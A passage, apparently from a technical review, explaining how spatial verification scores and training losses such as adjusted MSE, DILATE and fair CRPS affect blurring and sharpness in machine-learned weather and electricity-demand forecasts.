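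Transport has its own weakness with blurred forecasts. The flat 1 kW forecast contains the right amount of energy, and moving it to the real peak gives an average score of 2.38. Placing the whole peak in a random slot gives exactly the same average, because each kilowatt adds to the score according to how far it moves, whether or not others move with it. The score therefore does not distinguish between a realistic evening with its peak at a random time and a blurred mixture of all four evenings.

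The smoothed calculation gives even a perfect forecast a cost above zero, so Francis and colleagues subtract the cost of matching each map to itself, which gives the Sinkhorn divergence. They tested their scores on artificial shapes and real rain forecasts, then compared them with expert ratings of three American weather models on nine occasions in spring 2005. On average the scores agreed with the experts, whereas traditional scores had not. The evidence is limited, as they acknowledge, because there were few cases and the experts saw little difference between the models.

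### Location errors in global rain forecasts

Solving the transport problem exactly is too slow for a global map, because the computing time grows with the cube of the number of grid points. *Spatial verification of global precipitation forecasts* (Skok and Lledó, 2024) uses a fast approximation, the precipitation attribution distance. The method first matches rain that falls at the same point on both maps. It then picks a rainy point at random on one map, finds the nearest rainy point on the other, matches as much rain as both points have, and subtracts that amount from both. It repeats this step, alternating which map it picks from, until nothing is left to match. The score is the average distance between all matched points, weighted by the amount of rain matched. For a pair of ECMWF forecast maps with 6.6 million points each, this takes a minute or two on a single processor core.

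Late in the process, the method may match leftover rain in a European storm to rain near the equator. Skok and Lledó therefore leave rain unmatched if the nearest candidate is more than 3,000 km away. In one nine-day forecast, this cutoff lowered the average distance from 786 to 585 km and left only about 5 per cent of the rain unmatched. Cutoffs of 2,000 and 4,000 km gave different distances but the same ranking of regions and lead times.

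Skok and Lledó applied the method to seven years of six-hourly ECMWF rain forecasts, from June 2016 to May 2023. The average location error grew from about 180 km one day ahead to about 700 km nine days ahead, while the share of rain that fell at the same place on both maps dropped from about half to a quarter. The root mean square error was already large after one day and grew little afterwards, as we would expect from a score that ignores distance once the rain areas no longer overlap. Over the years, the location error fell by around 1 km per year for forecasts three and five days ahead, whereas the root mean square error showed almost no improvement. The absolute figures are probably too low, because they lacked good global observations and compared the forecasts with the same model's rain from the first hours after each start.

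A forecaster can artificially shorten the average distance between matched rain by multiplying all the forecast rain by a constant or adding a little everywhere, but this leaves more rain unmatched. Skok and Lledó therefore insist on considering both the distance and the amount of unmatched rain, and they don't call either forecast better when one has the shorter distance and the other has less unmatched rain. Smoothing the forecast often lowered the root mean square error, but it usually lengthened the distance at short lead times and had mixed effects at longer ones.

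Transport also accounts exactly for the double penalty. If the overlapping part of a forecast stays where it is, each kilowatt or millimetre that has to move adds one unit of false alarm and one of miss, so the total absolute error is twice the amount moved plus the amount left unmatched. In the household example, moving 4 kW explains the whole error of 8. *Quantifying double-penalty effects and mitigating their impact on forecast verification* uses a relationship of this kind to calculate what share of the mean absolute error comes from location errors of a given size. It also splits the mean squared error into three positive terms, one of which reflects the double penalty, so that verifiers can screen forecasts for it.

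### Ensembles

There is no established alignment score for probabilistic forecasts. Skok and Lledó mention a probabilistic version of their method only as a possible next step, and McClone and colleagues leave a probabilistic version of their forecasting method to future work. *A dataset of one-dimensional idealized probabilistic fields* describes spatial verification methods for probabilistic forecasts as underdeveloped. Its artificial cases are the first part of the Bridging The Gap project, which aims to help researchers develop and compare such methods.

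Some researchers score each member separately and then summarize the results. *SwAIther-Precip*, for example, takes the median of each SAL component over the members. In the household example, this discourages honest forecasts. The one-peak ensemble, with one member for each slot, has a median location error of 0.42 on average, compared with 0.33 for an ensemble whose members all peak in the second slot. Since the amplitude and structure components can be positive or negative, their medians can be zero when half the members have far too much rain and the other half far too little.

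A more promising idea is to replace the distance in the energy score with the adjusted error. With $w=1$ and absolute errors, the honest one-peak ensemble scores 1.5 on average. An ensemble with half its members in the first slot and half in the third gets a better score of 1, although its probabilities are wrong in every slot, so the score is improper. This happens because the adjusted error treats neighbouring slots as identical but slots further apart as fully distinct.

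A transport cost proportional to distance avoids this problem in time series. If all paths have the same total, the transport cost between two of them equals the sum of the absolute differences between their cumulative curves, and the energy score's formula stays proper with this distance. For the household, the honest ensemble scores 2.5 on average, and a forecast that is certain of a peak in the second slot scores 4. These are the CRPS values for the time of the peak, multiplied by 4 kW. However, real days differ in their totals, and on a two-dimensional map the transport cost no longer reduces to cumulative curves, so the score is no longer guaranteed to be proper.

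## What does a point-error loss do to a trained model?

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its output is from the right answer. Most forecasting networks use the mean squared error. A network trained on a score that favours flat forecasts will learn to produce them, whereas a person verifying forecasts can disregard that score.

Suppose we train a network on thousands of household evenings, and nothing in its input reveals which of four time slots will contain the 4 kW peak. Squared error pushes its output towards 1 kW in every slot, and absolute error pushes it towards zero. If the input shows that it is Thursday, when the peak falls in the fourth slot nine times in ten, the best output under squared error is 3.6 kW in the fourth slot and about 0.13 kW in each of the others. The network lowers the peak in proportion to the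 uncertainty about its timing. The same process, called blurring, removes fine detail from weather maps and weakens the storms on them.

### Why small features fade first

We can treat a weather map as a sum of waves of different lengths, from thousands of kilometres down to twice the grid spacing. The coherence at a given wavelength is the correlation between the forecast waves and the real ones. The earlier result for squared error implies that the best forecast keeps a fraction of each wave's amplitude equal to the coherence, and therefore a fraction of its variance equal to the coherence squared.

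The table assumes that a forecast gets every feature right except its position, which is off by a random distance with a standard deviation of 50 km.

| Wavelength | Coherence | Variance kept by the best forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 km | 0.99 | 98% |
| 400 km | 0.73 | 54% |
| 200 km | 0.29 | 8% |
| 100 km | 0.01 | 0% |

The same position error hardly affects a large weather system but removes a thunderstorm from the forecast almost completely.

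*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* proves a general version of this result. At each spatial scale, the forecast with the lowest squared error loses exactly the variance that is unpredictable from the starting conditions. The paper then compares ten AI weather models. The seven trained on squared error all lost fine detail at longer lead times, although their internal designs differed widely. By day five, forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern had less than half the real variance at wavelengths of about 500 km, and by day 15 this deficit had spread to about 1,300 km. The three models trained with other loss functions kept their fine detail, though one of them, Atlas, produced too much. The models also differ in data and training schedules, but the contrast makes the loss function the most likely cause.

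Training over several forecast steps makes the blurring worse. Most of these models forecast six hours ahead and then use their own output as the next input. Developers often finish training by penalizing errors over several such steps, and the positions of weather features are less certain at the later ones. *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (2025) notes that this stage blurs the forecasts to avoid the double penalty and is expected to increase the error of the six-hour forecast.

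### Splitting the error into amplitude and coherence

Subich and colleagues, at Canada's environment ministry, looked for a loss that would not reward blurring. They started by rewriting the squared error between a forecast $x$ and the actual weather $y$ as a sum over scales $k$:

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\sum_k\Bigl[\bigl(\sqrt{P_k(x)}-\sqrt{P_k(y)}\bigr)^2+2\sqrt{P_k(x)P_k(y)}\,(1-C_k)\Bigr].$$

Here $P_k$ is the power, or variance, of the waves at scale $k$, and $C_k$ is their coherence. The first term penalizes waves of the wrong amplitude, and the second penalizes waves in the wrong place. But the forecast's amplitude also appears in the second term, so a network can reduce the penalty for misplaced waves by making them smaller.

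Subich and colleagues observed this while training a coarse version of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. For temperature waves about 400 km long, the ratio of forecast to real amplitude stayed close to the coherence for almost all of training. The network quickly learned to smooth these waves, then slowly restored part of their amplitude as it got better at predicting them.

Their adjusted loss changes one factor:

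$$\mathrm{AMSE}=\sum_k\Bigl[\bigl(\sqrt{P_k(x)}-\sqrt{P_k(y)}\bigr)^2+2\max\bigl(P_k(x),P_k(y)\bigr)(1-C_k)\Bigr].$$

If the forecast's waves are smaller than the real ones, the maximum in the second term is the real power, which the network cannot change. Shrinking the waves further increases the first term without changing the second. The best amplitude is therefore the real one, however low the coherence. The next table shows both losses for a single scale with a real power of 1 and a coherence of 0.5.

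| Forecast amplitude | Squared error | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 1.31 | 1.63 |

The two losses agree when the amplitude is right, so the adjustment leaves the loss of a displaced forecast unchanged and raises that of a blurred one. For the household, we can apply the adjustment by treating the four slots as a ring, so that a shifted peak has the same power at every scale. A peak in the wrong slot still has a loss of 32, whether it is one slot out or two. The loss of the flat 1 kW forecast rises from 12 to 36, if we count the coherence as zero where the forecast has no variation. A peak in a randomly chosen slot has an average loss of 24, so a network now has a lower loss on average if it guesses a slot than if it spreads the demand.

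The adjusted loss does not control how the waves combine. A forecast of 2, 2, 2 and −2 kW has the same power at every scale as a single 4 kW peak, and its average loss is also 24, although no household uses electricity in that pattern. Subich and colleagues say correct amplitudes are necessary for a plausible forecast. They also note that their method suits rainfall poorly because rain is patchy and never negative.

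### Fine-tuning GraphCast

Subich and colleagues continued training the published GraphCast model, which has a quarter-degree grid, with the adjusted loss. They used weather data from 2016 to 2021, starting with single six-hour steps and gradually extending the sequences to 12 steps, or three days. This took 26.2 GPU-days, whereas training a model of similar size from scratch takes about a GPU-year. They tested the result on 2022 data.

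The study measured sharpness by effective resolution, the smallest scale at which a model behaves realistically. The original GraphCast's five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of the real power at a wavelength of about 1,250 km. The retrained model never clearly lost that much. Its longer forecasts had too much power at the finest scales, so the study set its effective resolution at about 160 km, where the excess begins. The first figure therefore marks missing detail and the second marks noise. A version trained only on single steps produced more noise, with an effective resolution of about 450 km, and was less accurate at long lead times.

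The sharper, retrained model predicted the strength of tropical cyclones better than the original, with the same position errors. In five-day forecasts for 28 September 2022, both versions placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its actual position, but the original made it unrealistically weak. Across that summer's cyclones, the original forecast weaker storms at longer lead times, whereas the retrained model's storms stayed about as strong as those in ECMWF's starting data, which were themselves somewhat too weak. The equal position errors fit the wave picture, since large-scale winds steer a cyclone and training on squared error leaves those winds nearly intact.

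At North American weather stations, the original model's five-day forecasts of wind speed were too low across the whole range, especially in summer. The retrained model matched the distribution in the ECMWF data, but those winds were still weaker than the ones observed at the stations. The strongest 2 per cent of observed winds in one season were above about 11.5 m/s, compared with about 10 m/s in the ECMWF data. Retraining hardly changed the temperature extremes, because they depend largely on local elevation, which the model always has.

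Restoring the amplitude must raise the squared error of a single forecast if nothing else changes, though only a little at scales with high coherence. Most of the variance in pressure and temperature lies at such scales, so the total error should rise only slightly. Subich and colleagues do not report this error for single forecasts. They averaged nine forecasts started 12 hours apart and found little change in the error of the average. Averaging smooths the forecasts, so this test misses most of the error that sharpness adds to a single forecast.

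As an ensemble, the nine forecasts had a better CRPS than the original model's for most variables, though not for rain at short lead times. Part of the gain came from the extra training. When Subich and colleagues retrained the model with other losses, ordinary squared error also improved many of the scores, and absolute error had the best CRPS in eight of the 12 combinations of variable and lead time they compared. Both alternatives still blurred the fine scales, so the sharpest model did not always have the best probabilistic score.

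### Tests by other groups

In *FastNet*, Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025) tested the adjusted loss on a separate model, built by the Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute with a grid spacing of about 1°, and reported results for single forecasts. The root mean square error was only a few per cent higher than after training on squared error alone, and the power at medium and small scales was much closer to reality. For Hurricane Ian, the model trained with the adjusted loss recovered much of the storm's structure and wind strength, but the central pressure was still too high. This model also tended somewhat to overestimate the most intense winds of 2022.

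The network's internal mesh left a honeycomb pattern in the forecasts that the loss did not remove. Dunstan and colleagues removed it by also penalizing errors in the differences between neighbouring points. On its own, this change raised the root mean square error. In long-range forecasts of Storm Ciarán in November 2023, the storm centre was well west of its real position, and the double penalty made the error worse. A model combining all their changes scored about as well as the one trained on squared error.

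Squared error also weakens winds whose direction is uncertain. Weather models describe wind by two components, one from west to east and one from south to north. If a 10 m/s wind is equally likely to blow east or north, averaging the components gives a wind of only 7.1 m/s towards the north-east. Dunstan and colleagues therefore scored speed and direction separately in the loss, with extra weight on speed. This reduced the model's bias towards weak winds but made its wind directions less accurate in strong winds, and the strongest winds remained too weak.

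At finer grid spacings there are more small features to misplace. Chappell, Arana and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5 km model for the United Kingdom with squared error, a Fourier version of the adjusted loss and a new wavelet version, in *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models*. Each Fourier wave extends across the whole map, so an error in one place affects the training signal everywhere, whereas a wavelet covers a limited area and keeps the signal near the feature that caused the error. Subich and colleagues had suggested wavelets for regional models.

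Chappell and colleagues compared the forecasts with observations throughout 2023:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Power at each scale | Wavelet loss closest to reality, squared error furthest |
| Root mean square error | Squared error usually slightly better than wavelet loss |
| Neighbourhood CRPS | Wavelet loss generally better than squared error, most clearly for wind |
| Fractions skill score for rain, one day ahead | Wavelet loss best at most thresholds and scales |
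| Heaviest rain | Too weak in all three models |

The wavelet model used its loss from the beginning of training, including for the global part of the forecast, while the Fourier model used its loss only for the British region and only in the later stages. Some of the wavelet model's lead over the Fourier model may therefore come from the longer use of a sharpening loss. The neighbourhood CRPS here pools only the forecast values, and Chappell and colleagues warn that a better score could reflect better intensity or less bias as well as tolerance of displacement.

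*Learning to Advect* (2026) reports coherence as well as amplitude because extra detail is useful only if it resembles the real weather. Its model, PARADIS, kept more of the real variance at small scales than the comparison model and had higher coherence there, so the extra detail was not just noise.

The opposite problem arises in *Vernier* (2026), which forecasts wind at scales below a kilometre. Without a correction, the network copied patterns from one of its inputs into the wind forecast. *Vernier* corrects this with a loss that penalizes fine-scale power only when it exceeds 2.5 times that of a reference wind field. The uncorrected model had the lowest wind speed error, so here too the more realistic map was somewhat less accurate.

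Some losses that use Fourier waves do not prevent blurring. *MambaRain* (2026), a model that forecasts rain up to three hours ahead, adds the squared differences between the forecast's and the observation's Fourier coefficients to its loss. By Parseval's theorem, that sum equals the ordinary squared error apart from a constant factor, so minimizing it leads to the same smooth forecast. A loss changes the result only if it treats or weights amplitude and position differently. Among losses that do, the exact choice may not matter much. *Pointwise is Pointless?* (2026) found that two of them, one comparing the logarithms of the power at each scale and one comparing the structure of image patches, led to broadly similar rain forecasts.

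### Neighbourhood scores as losses

Researchers tried spatial scores as losses before the adjusted squared error existed. In *Can we integrate spatial verification methods into neural-network loss functions*, Lagerquist and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) trained 336 copies of a network, each with a different loss, to forecast thunderstorms around Taiwan one hour ahead from satellite images. The losses combined common scores, including the Brier score and the fractions skill score (FSS), with neighbourhoods of various sizes or with filters that isolate a range of scales.

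Many of the losses gave visibly poor forecasts. The critical success index, another name for the threat score, produced large areas with a forecast thunderstorm chance of 95 per cent or more. The Dice coefficient, which in the version used also rewards correct forecasts of no storm, usually produced chances below 5 per cent. Neighbourhoods of 25 by 25 pixels produced checkerboard patterns.

Lagerquist and Ebert-Uphoff ranked the 120 networks they kept on all 336 measures, which they grouped by spatial filter. For 39 of the 40 filters, the best network had trained on a form of the FSS. That form had no neighbourhood for 20 filters and had one for only four. So the tolerance of displacement, which is the reason for using the FSS in verification, contributed little to its success as a loss.

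In the household example, with a neighbourhood of one slot, the best forecast under the FSS is a 50 per cent chance of the peak in every slot, twice the true chance. The loss therefore counteracts the tendency to forecast almost nothing, but its best forecast is still flat. If the neighbourhood covers the whole evening, every forecast with the right total gets a perfect score, so the loss does not penalise a network for inventing fine patterns. Lagerquist and Ebert-Uphoff attribute the checkerboards to this kind of freedom. Their ranking may also have favoured the FSS, because several of the other measures reward forecasting a rare event too often. However, networks trained with scale filters gave much better calibrated probabilities than the one without any spatial treatment.

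### Alignment losses for time series

For time series, researchers turned alignment scores into losses. Dynamic time warping is hard to train on, because a tiny change in the forecast can abruptly switch the best alignment. Cuturi and Blondel (2017), in *Soft-DTW*, replaced the minimum over alignments with a smooth version that takes all of them into account:

$$-\gamma\log\sum_A e^{-c(A)/\gamma}.$$

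Here $c(A)$ is the total error under alignment $A$, and a smaller $\gamma$ brings the result closer to ordinary time warping. *Differentiable Divergences Between Time Series* (2020) found that this loss can be negative and that, with squared differences, it is never smallest when the forecast equals the outcome. Even a network that could predict perfectly would therefore learn to produce something slightly different. To fix these faults, the paper subtracts half of each series' loss against itself, much like the correction in the Sinkhorn divergence. *Soft-MSM* (2026) extends the smoothing to the move-split-merge score.

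Alignment alone ignores timing, so a network could put a peak hours too early without any penalty. Le Guen and Thome (2019), in *Shape and Time Distortion Loss for Training Deep Time Series Forecasting Models*, added a timing term in a loss they called DILATE:

$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{shape}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{time}}.$$

The shape term is the smooth time-warping loss. The timing term sums the squared time gaps between matched points, so it grows with the size of the shift. A user can also make it penalize late forecasts more than early ones, which is what Haben and colleagues wanted for battery charging. *Deep Time Series Forecasting with Shape and Temporal Criteria* (2021) explains that the two terms are separate because the loss could not distinguish errors of shape from errors of time if timing also influenced the choice of alignment.

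Le Guen and Thome tested the DILATE loss on artificial series with sudden steps, on heartbeats and on road traffic. Networks trained with it were significantly better on measures of shape and timing than networks trained on squared error, and still did well on squared error. *Deep learning for spatio-temporal forecasting* (2022), a later account of the method, describes the two as equivalent on squared error. With enough data, training on another loss should not give a lower squared error than training on squared error itself, and a sharper forecast should add more squared error when the timing is more uncertain. In the artificial series, the step came within three time points of a position that the input revealed, so its timing was not very uncertain. The result may not carry over to a household whose peak could come at any time.

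In the household example, with empty slots before and after the evening, any forecast with a single 4 kW peak has the right shape. The timing term is smallest on average when that peak is near the middle of the evening. Ignoring the smoothing, DILATE with equal weights would therefore favour forecasting a sharp peak in the second or third slot every evening, although the actual peak is no more likely to fall in those slots than in the others.

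### What a single sharp forecast means

A network trained on squared error forecasts the average of the possible outcomes, while one trained on a sharper loss forecasts something closer to a single plausible outcome. The sharper forecast's value at a given place or time is no longer the expected value, and using it as one can cause large errors. For a supplier with a thousand such houses, the blurred forecast of 1 kW in every slot gives the right total. A sharp network that receives the same input for every house puts every peak in the same slot, so the supplier would prepare for 4,000 kW in that slot and nothing in the other three.

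The sharp forecast also contains less information about its own reliability. A network trained on squared error forecasts a Thursday peak of 3.6 kW when the timing is fairly certain and a flat 1 kW when it is unknown. A sharp network forecasts a 4 kW peak in both cases. Similarly, a forecaster looking at a sharp weather map cannot tell which storms the model could locate and which it added only to make the map realistic.

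Which forecast is better depends on its use. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* contrasts someone who checks the forecast for one location on a phone with a meteorologist who uses a single model run to picture the atmosphere. The smooth forecast suits the phone user, at least if the loss matches what that person wants to know. The meteorologist needs fronts and storms of realistic strength, and can allow for errors in their position.

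Running a sharp model several times from slightly different starting conditions recovers some of the lost information, because a storm's position varies between runs when it is uncertain. In the nine-run test by Subich and colleagues, the original GraphCast's forecasts differed too little from one another, and the retrained model's differed more.

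## Does training on a probabilistic score cure the blurring?

A network trained on squared error blurs its forecasts because it can produce only one value for each place and time. Developers can instead make it produce several forecasts by feeding it random numbers along with the current weather, so that each new draw gives a different forecast. The training loss, usually a form of the CRPS, scores a few of these forecasts together as a small ensemble.

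### Why the spread term works

For two members $x_1$ and $x_2$ and an outcome $y$, the loss at each point is

$$\tfrac12\bigl(|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|\bigr)-\tfrac12|x_1-x_2|.$$

The first term penalizes both members for their distance from the outcome, and the second rewards them for differing from each other. Statisticians call this version the fair CRPS. Its average over many draws equals the CRPS of the full distribution the network can produce. The ordinary ensemble formula also averages in each member's zero difference from itself, which halves the weight of the second term when there are two members.

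Suppose a network has learned to put one household peak in a random slot each time it runs, but can still adjust the peak's height. The table gives the loss summed over the four slots and averaged over many evenings.

| Height of the forecast peaks | Average error alone | Ordinary CRPS, two members | Fair CRPS, two members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 kW | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 kW | 4.5 | 4.13 | 3.75 |
| 2 kW | 5 | 4.25 | 3.5 |
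| 4 kW (the real height) | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 5 kW | 7 | 5.13 | 3.25 |

Without the spread term, each extra kilowatt of peak height raises the loss by at least 0.5, so the network would flatten its peaks to zero. Under the fair CRPS, each extra kilowatt lowers the loss by 0.25 until the peaks reach their real height. With two members, the ordinary CRPS still favours peaks of zero, so developers who train on very small ensembles correct the score for ensemble size.

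The fair CRPS has its own weakness, because if one of two members exactly equals the outcome, the loss is zero whatever the other member's value. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) therefore trained ECMWF's ensemble model AIFS-CRPS on a mix of 95 per cent fair and 5 per cent ordinary CRPS. With this mix, an extra kilowatt still lowers the loss by 0.23 in the household example.

The same argument applies to weather maps. In the earlier result for squared error, the outcome had a variance of 1 and the best single forecast had a variance of $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is its correlation with the outcome. An ensemble member drawn from the correct forecast distribution adds random detail with the missing variance, $1-\rho^2$, so it varies as much as the outcome. The added detail looks realistic but is usually in the wrong place, so the member's correlation with the outcome is only $\rho^2$. With a typical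 position error of 50 km, the best squared-error forecast keeps 8 per cent of the variance at a wavelength of 200 km. The ensemble member keeps all of it, but its correlation with the real features at that scale is only 0.08.

Averaging the members brings back the smooth forecast. *Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) gives an example from 19 July 2022, when temperatures in England passed 40 °C for the first time on record. The temperature over England and northern France was 9.35 °C above normal. In the forecast made five days earlier, the 51 CRPS-trained members averaged 7.7 °C above normal, but individual members ranged from 4.1 to 12.1 °C.

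### Diffusion models

Diffusion models learn to sample whole maps. During training, developers add random noise to a real map, in amounts from slight to overwhelming, and the network learns to recover the clean map from the noisy one and the preceding weather. The loss is typically a squared error, but the noisy map often still shows where the event is, which limits the blurring this loss would otherwise encourage.

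Suppose we mix a real household evening half and half with noise that has a standard deviation of 1 kW. The slot with the peak is then at about 2 kW and the others at about zero, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 kW. The network can nearly always tell which slot has the peak, so its best answer is close to 4 kW there and zero elsewhere. The best answer is 1 kW in every slot only when the noise hides the evening completely.

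To make a forecast, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in many steps. The first steps hardly favour any slot, but once one happens to stand out, the later steps build it into a full peak and clear the others. Because the network removes noise from the whole evening at once, each sample should have one peak, and a new draw of noise can put it in another slot.

GenCast, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, works this way on a quarter-degree grid in steps of 12 hours. Cheon cites its main result, that it beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2 per cent of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time. It is slower than a CRPS-trained network because it has to run many times for each forecast step instead of once.

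### The main systems

The CRPS-trained models differ mainly in how they introduce randomness. AIFS-CRPS draws separate noise for each point of its internal grid. The FGN model in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, also from Google DeepMind, draws only 32 random numbers for the whole globe at each step. FourCastNet 3 (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025), developed mostly at NVIDIA, uses noise maps that vary smoothly over several distances and periods. Cheon's Sonny-ENS uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

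| Model | Training loss | Time step | Training compute | Time for one 15-day member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | Error in removing noise | 12 hours | 160 TPU-days | 8 minutes |
| AIFS-CRPS | Almost fair CRPS, 2 members | 6 hours | 896 GPU-days | 4 minutes |
| FGN | Fair CRPS, 2 members | 6 hours | 490 TPU-days | Under 1 minute |
| FourCastNet 3 | CRPS at each point and each wavelength, 16 members | 6 hours | Over 3,300 GPU-days | 1 minute |
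| Sonny-ENS | Fair CRPS, 2 members | 12 hours | 2.7 GPU-days | About 1.4 seconds |

The chips differ in speed, so the compute and timing figures are only roughly comparable. Sonny-ENS also uses a 1.5-degree grid, much coarser than the quarter-degree grids behind the table's other figures. The FourCastNet 3 figure covers only the first and longest stage of training, which used 1,024 GPUs for 78 hours.

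All four CRPS-trained models beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on most measures. AIFS-CRPS improved most upper-air scores by 5 to 20 per cent. An earlier version of AIFS, trained on squared error, lost fine detail over the forecast, but the members of AIFS-CRPS had no visible blurring after ten days. FGN had a lower CRPS than GenCast on 99.9 per cent of targets, by 6.5 per cent on average, and FourCastNet 3 came close to GenCast.

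Results from Sonny-ENS suggest that much of the gain doesn't require a large budget. Cheon first trained the network on an ordinary point error, then switched to the fair CRPS for only five passes through the data, and finally trained it on forecasts of one to three days. Its average CRPS in 2022 was 8.3 per cent lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, though FGN's was a further 6.3 per cent lower.

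The choice between diffusion and the CRPS may matter less than the rest of the design. In *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026) trained one network design, Atlas, separately with diffusion, stochastic interpolants (a related method) and the CRPS. They report leading results with all three. Of the ten AI models in the comparison described earlier, Atlas was the only one with too much fine detail.

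Weather services now use both kinds of forecast. ECMWF has run a single-forecast model trained on squared error operationally since 25 February 2025 (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025). It also runs a CRPS-trained ensemble with a grid spacing of about 28 km (*Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging*, 2026). Google has adapted GenCast to operational data for its WeatherNext family of models and publishes the forecasts.

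### What a point-by-point loss leaves open

The CRPS at each point uses only the marginal distribution there, so training on it doesn't teach a network how to combine values into a map. Even a household network that draws a single random number for all four slots could learn either to put one peak in a random slot or to forecast four peaks on a quarter of evenings and none on the rest, because both have the same loss.

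Yet FGN learned realistic maps from such a loss. Its CRPS was 8.7 per cent better than GenCast's for area averages and 7.5 per cent better for area maxima, although GenCast learned from whole maps. The FGN researchers conjecture that this happens because all 87 million output values depend on the same 32 random numbers and the network applies the same operations everywhere, so the easiest way to get every marginal right may be to learn how places vary together.

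Another possible explanation is that multi-step training teaches joint structure indirectly. Most of these models finish training on forecasts of several steps, and a map with the wrong structure at one step should lead to worse marginals at the next. But in a test of this explanation, a smaller version of FGN trained only on single steps still beat GenCast on almost every measure.

The tight constraint may also cause faults. Some FGN forecasts contain faint honeycomb patterns that match the network's internal mesh. The researchers suspect that 32 numbers may be slightly too few, which would create false links between neighbouring points. One training run also produced a network with unstable forecasts, which they found by checking the power at each scale. They trained a replacement from a different random start.

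### From blur to noise

Networks trained on the CRPS alone more often produce too much variation at small scales, the opposite of blurring. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel, 2025) uses an artificial test to show why the loss permits this. The real field was a sine wave of random position, and the forecast was an ensemble of eight such waves. The point-by-point CRPS did not depend on the forecast's wavelength, because a randomly placed sine wave has the same distribution of values at any one point whether it is long or short.

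One proposed fix is to split each map into bands, a smooth part and the remaining fine detail, and apply the CRPS to each. In the sine-wave test, a version with three bands identified the real wavelength. In AIFS-CRPS, a version with two bands left the forecast scores practically unchanged but removed much of the excess fine detail, especially from pressure patterns, which are naturally smooth. Some excess remained at the smallest scales.

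Part of the noise arises because AIFS-CRPS builds each forecast by adding a predicted change to the previous map. To move a storm, the network has to erase it exactly from its old position, and small errors leave traces that build up from step to step. ECMWF's researchers therefore reduced the previous map to a grid of about 300 km before adding the change, so that the network has to generate the fine detail anew at each step. This kept the amount of small-scale variation stable, with only a slight excess.

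Bonev and colleagues added a term to the loss of FourCastNet 3 that applies the CRPS to the waves of all wavelengths that make up each map. They point out that a sum of point-by-point CRPS values is not strictly proper. Fifteen days ahead, the power of a FourCastNet 3 member was within about 20 per cent of the real atmosphere's at every scale, and maps 30 days ahead were still sharp. Bonev and colleagues credit both the loss and the network's design, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the extra term.

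*Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) reports a more controlled test. Its climate emulator is trained with a loss that gives a weight of 0.9 to the CRPS at each point and 0.1 to an energy score for the waves. A version trained on the CRPS alone produced too much small-scale noise in daily rainfall, and adding the energy score suppressed it.

The broadest comparison is by Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*. They first trained three versions of AIFS-CRPS on a grid of about one degree: one with the CRPS, one with an energy score for the whole globe, and one with an energy score for small neighbourhoods plus a weak global one. Outside the tropics, the three had about the same skill. In the tropics, the neighbourhood version did best, and the version trained with the global energy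 score did somewhat worse than the other two.

They then trained smaller models with 12 different losses and compared the power at each scale:

| Type of loss | Small-scale variation |
|---|---|
| CRPS at each point | Poorly controlled |
| Energy score for the whole globe | Poorly controlled, no better than the CRPS |
| CRPS plus a score for the waves | Better, but less so than with separate scales |
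| The same with extra weights for each band of wavelengths | Similar to separate scales |
| Scores applied to separate scales | Much more realistic |

The global energy score is strictly proper, but it is too insensitive to errors in the dependence among thousands of grid points to guide training. The weight given to each scale and variable mattered at least as much as the choice of score. Some of the scale-aware losses overcorrected slightly and left too little fine detail early in the forecast. Lang and colleagues caution that larger models, longer training or finer grids could change these results. According to their 2026 paper, ECMWF's operational ensemble now uses the loss that treats scales separately.

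A model can score well at single points and still get the spatial structure wrong. *EnScale* (2025) compares methods that add fine detail to coarse climate simulations. One benchmark, EasyUQ, had a good CRPS at single points but a poor one for the maxima of ten-by-ten-point patches, because it had too much variation at small scales and too little at large ones. A diffusion model and the paper's own model, which was trained on proper scores, both closely matched the real amount of variation at each scale, although the paper's model had slightly too much fine detail in rainfall and sunshine.

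### Too much or too little spread

A proper score also rewards the right amount of spread, but training doesn't always produce it. Forecasters check this by dividing the ensemble's spread by the error of its mean, and the ratio should be close to 1. Earlier ensembles of several networks trained on squared error usually had too little spread.

AIFS-CRPS had too much spread for pressure patterns outside the tropics, probably because it started from ECMWF's initial conditions, which include extra perturbations designed for a less accurate model. For most surface variables, its spread was much smaller than the physics-based ensemble's. Its rain forecasts were better than that ensemble's for about eight days and worse after that, which Lang and colleagues attribute to the reduced spread. FourCastNet 3 had slightly too much spread on the first day and then too little for a while. Sonny-ENS's ratio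 of spread to error averaged 0.99.

Cheon also found that dropout introduced most of the differences between members in the tropics, but that they grew fastest in the mid-latitude storm tracks. Over three days, the spread of a pressure measure grew 4.2 times near 50° north and only 1.5 times at the equator. The pattern had a correlation of 0.91 with a standard measure of where the atmosphere amplifies small disturbances, although the training did not specify it.

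### Peaks in time series

For household demand, Gilbert and colleagues improved the forecast of peaks by mixing a separate peak forecast into an ordinary probabilistic one. But the mixture can count the same peak twice. If the ordinary forecast for our household already gives each slot a 25 per cent chance of 4 kW, mixing in the same chance from a peak forecast raises it to 44 per cent and worsens the CRPS from 3 to 3.56.

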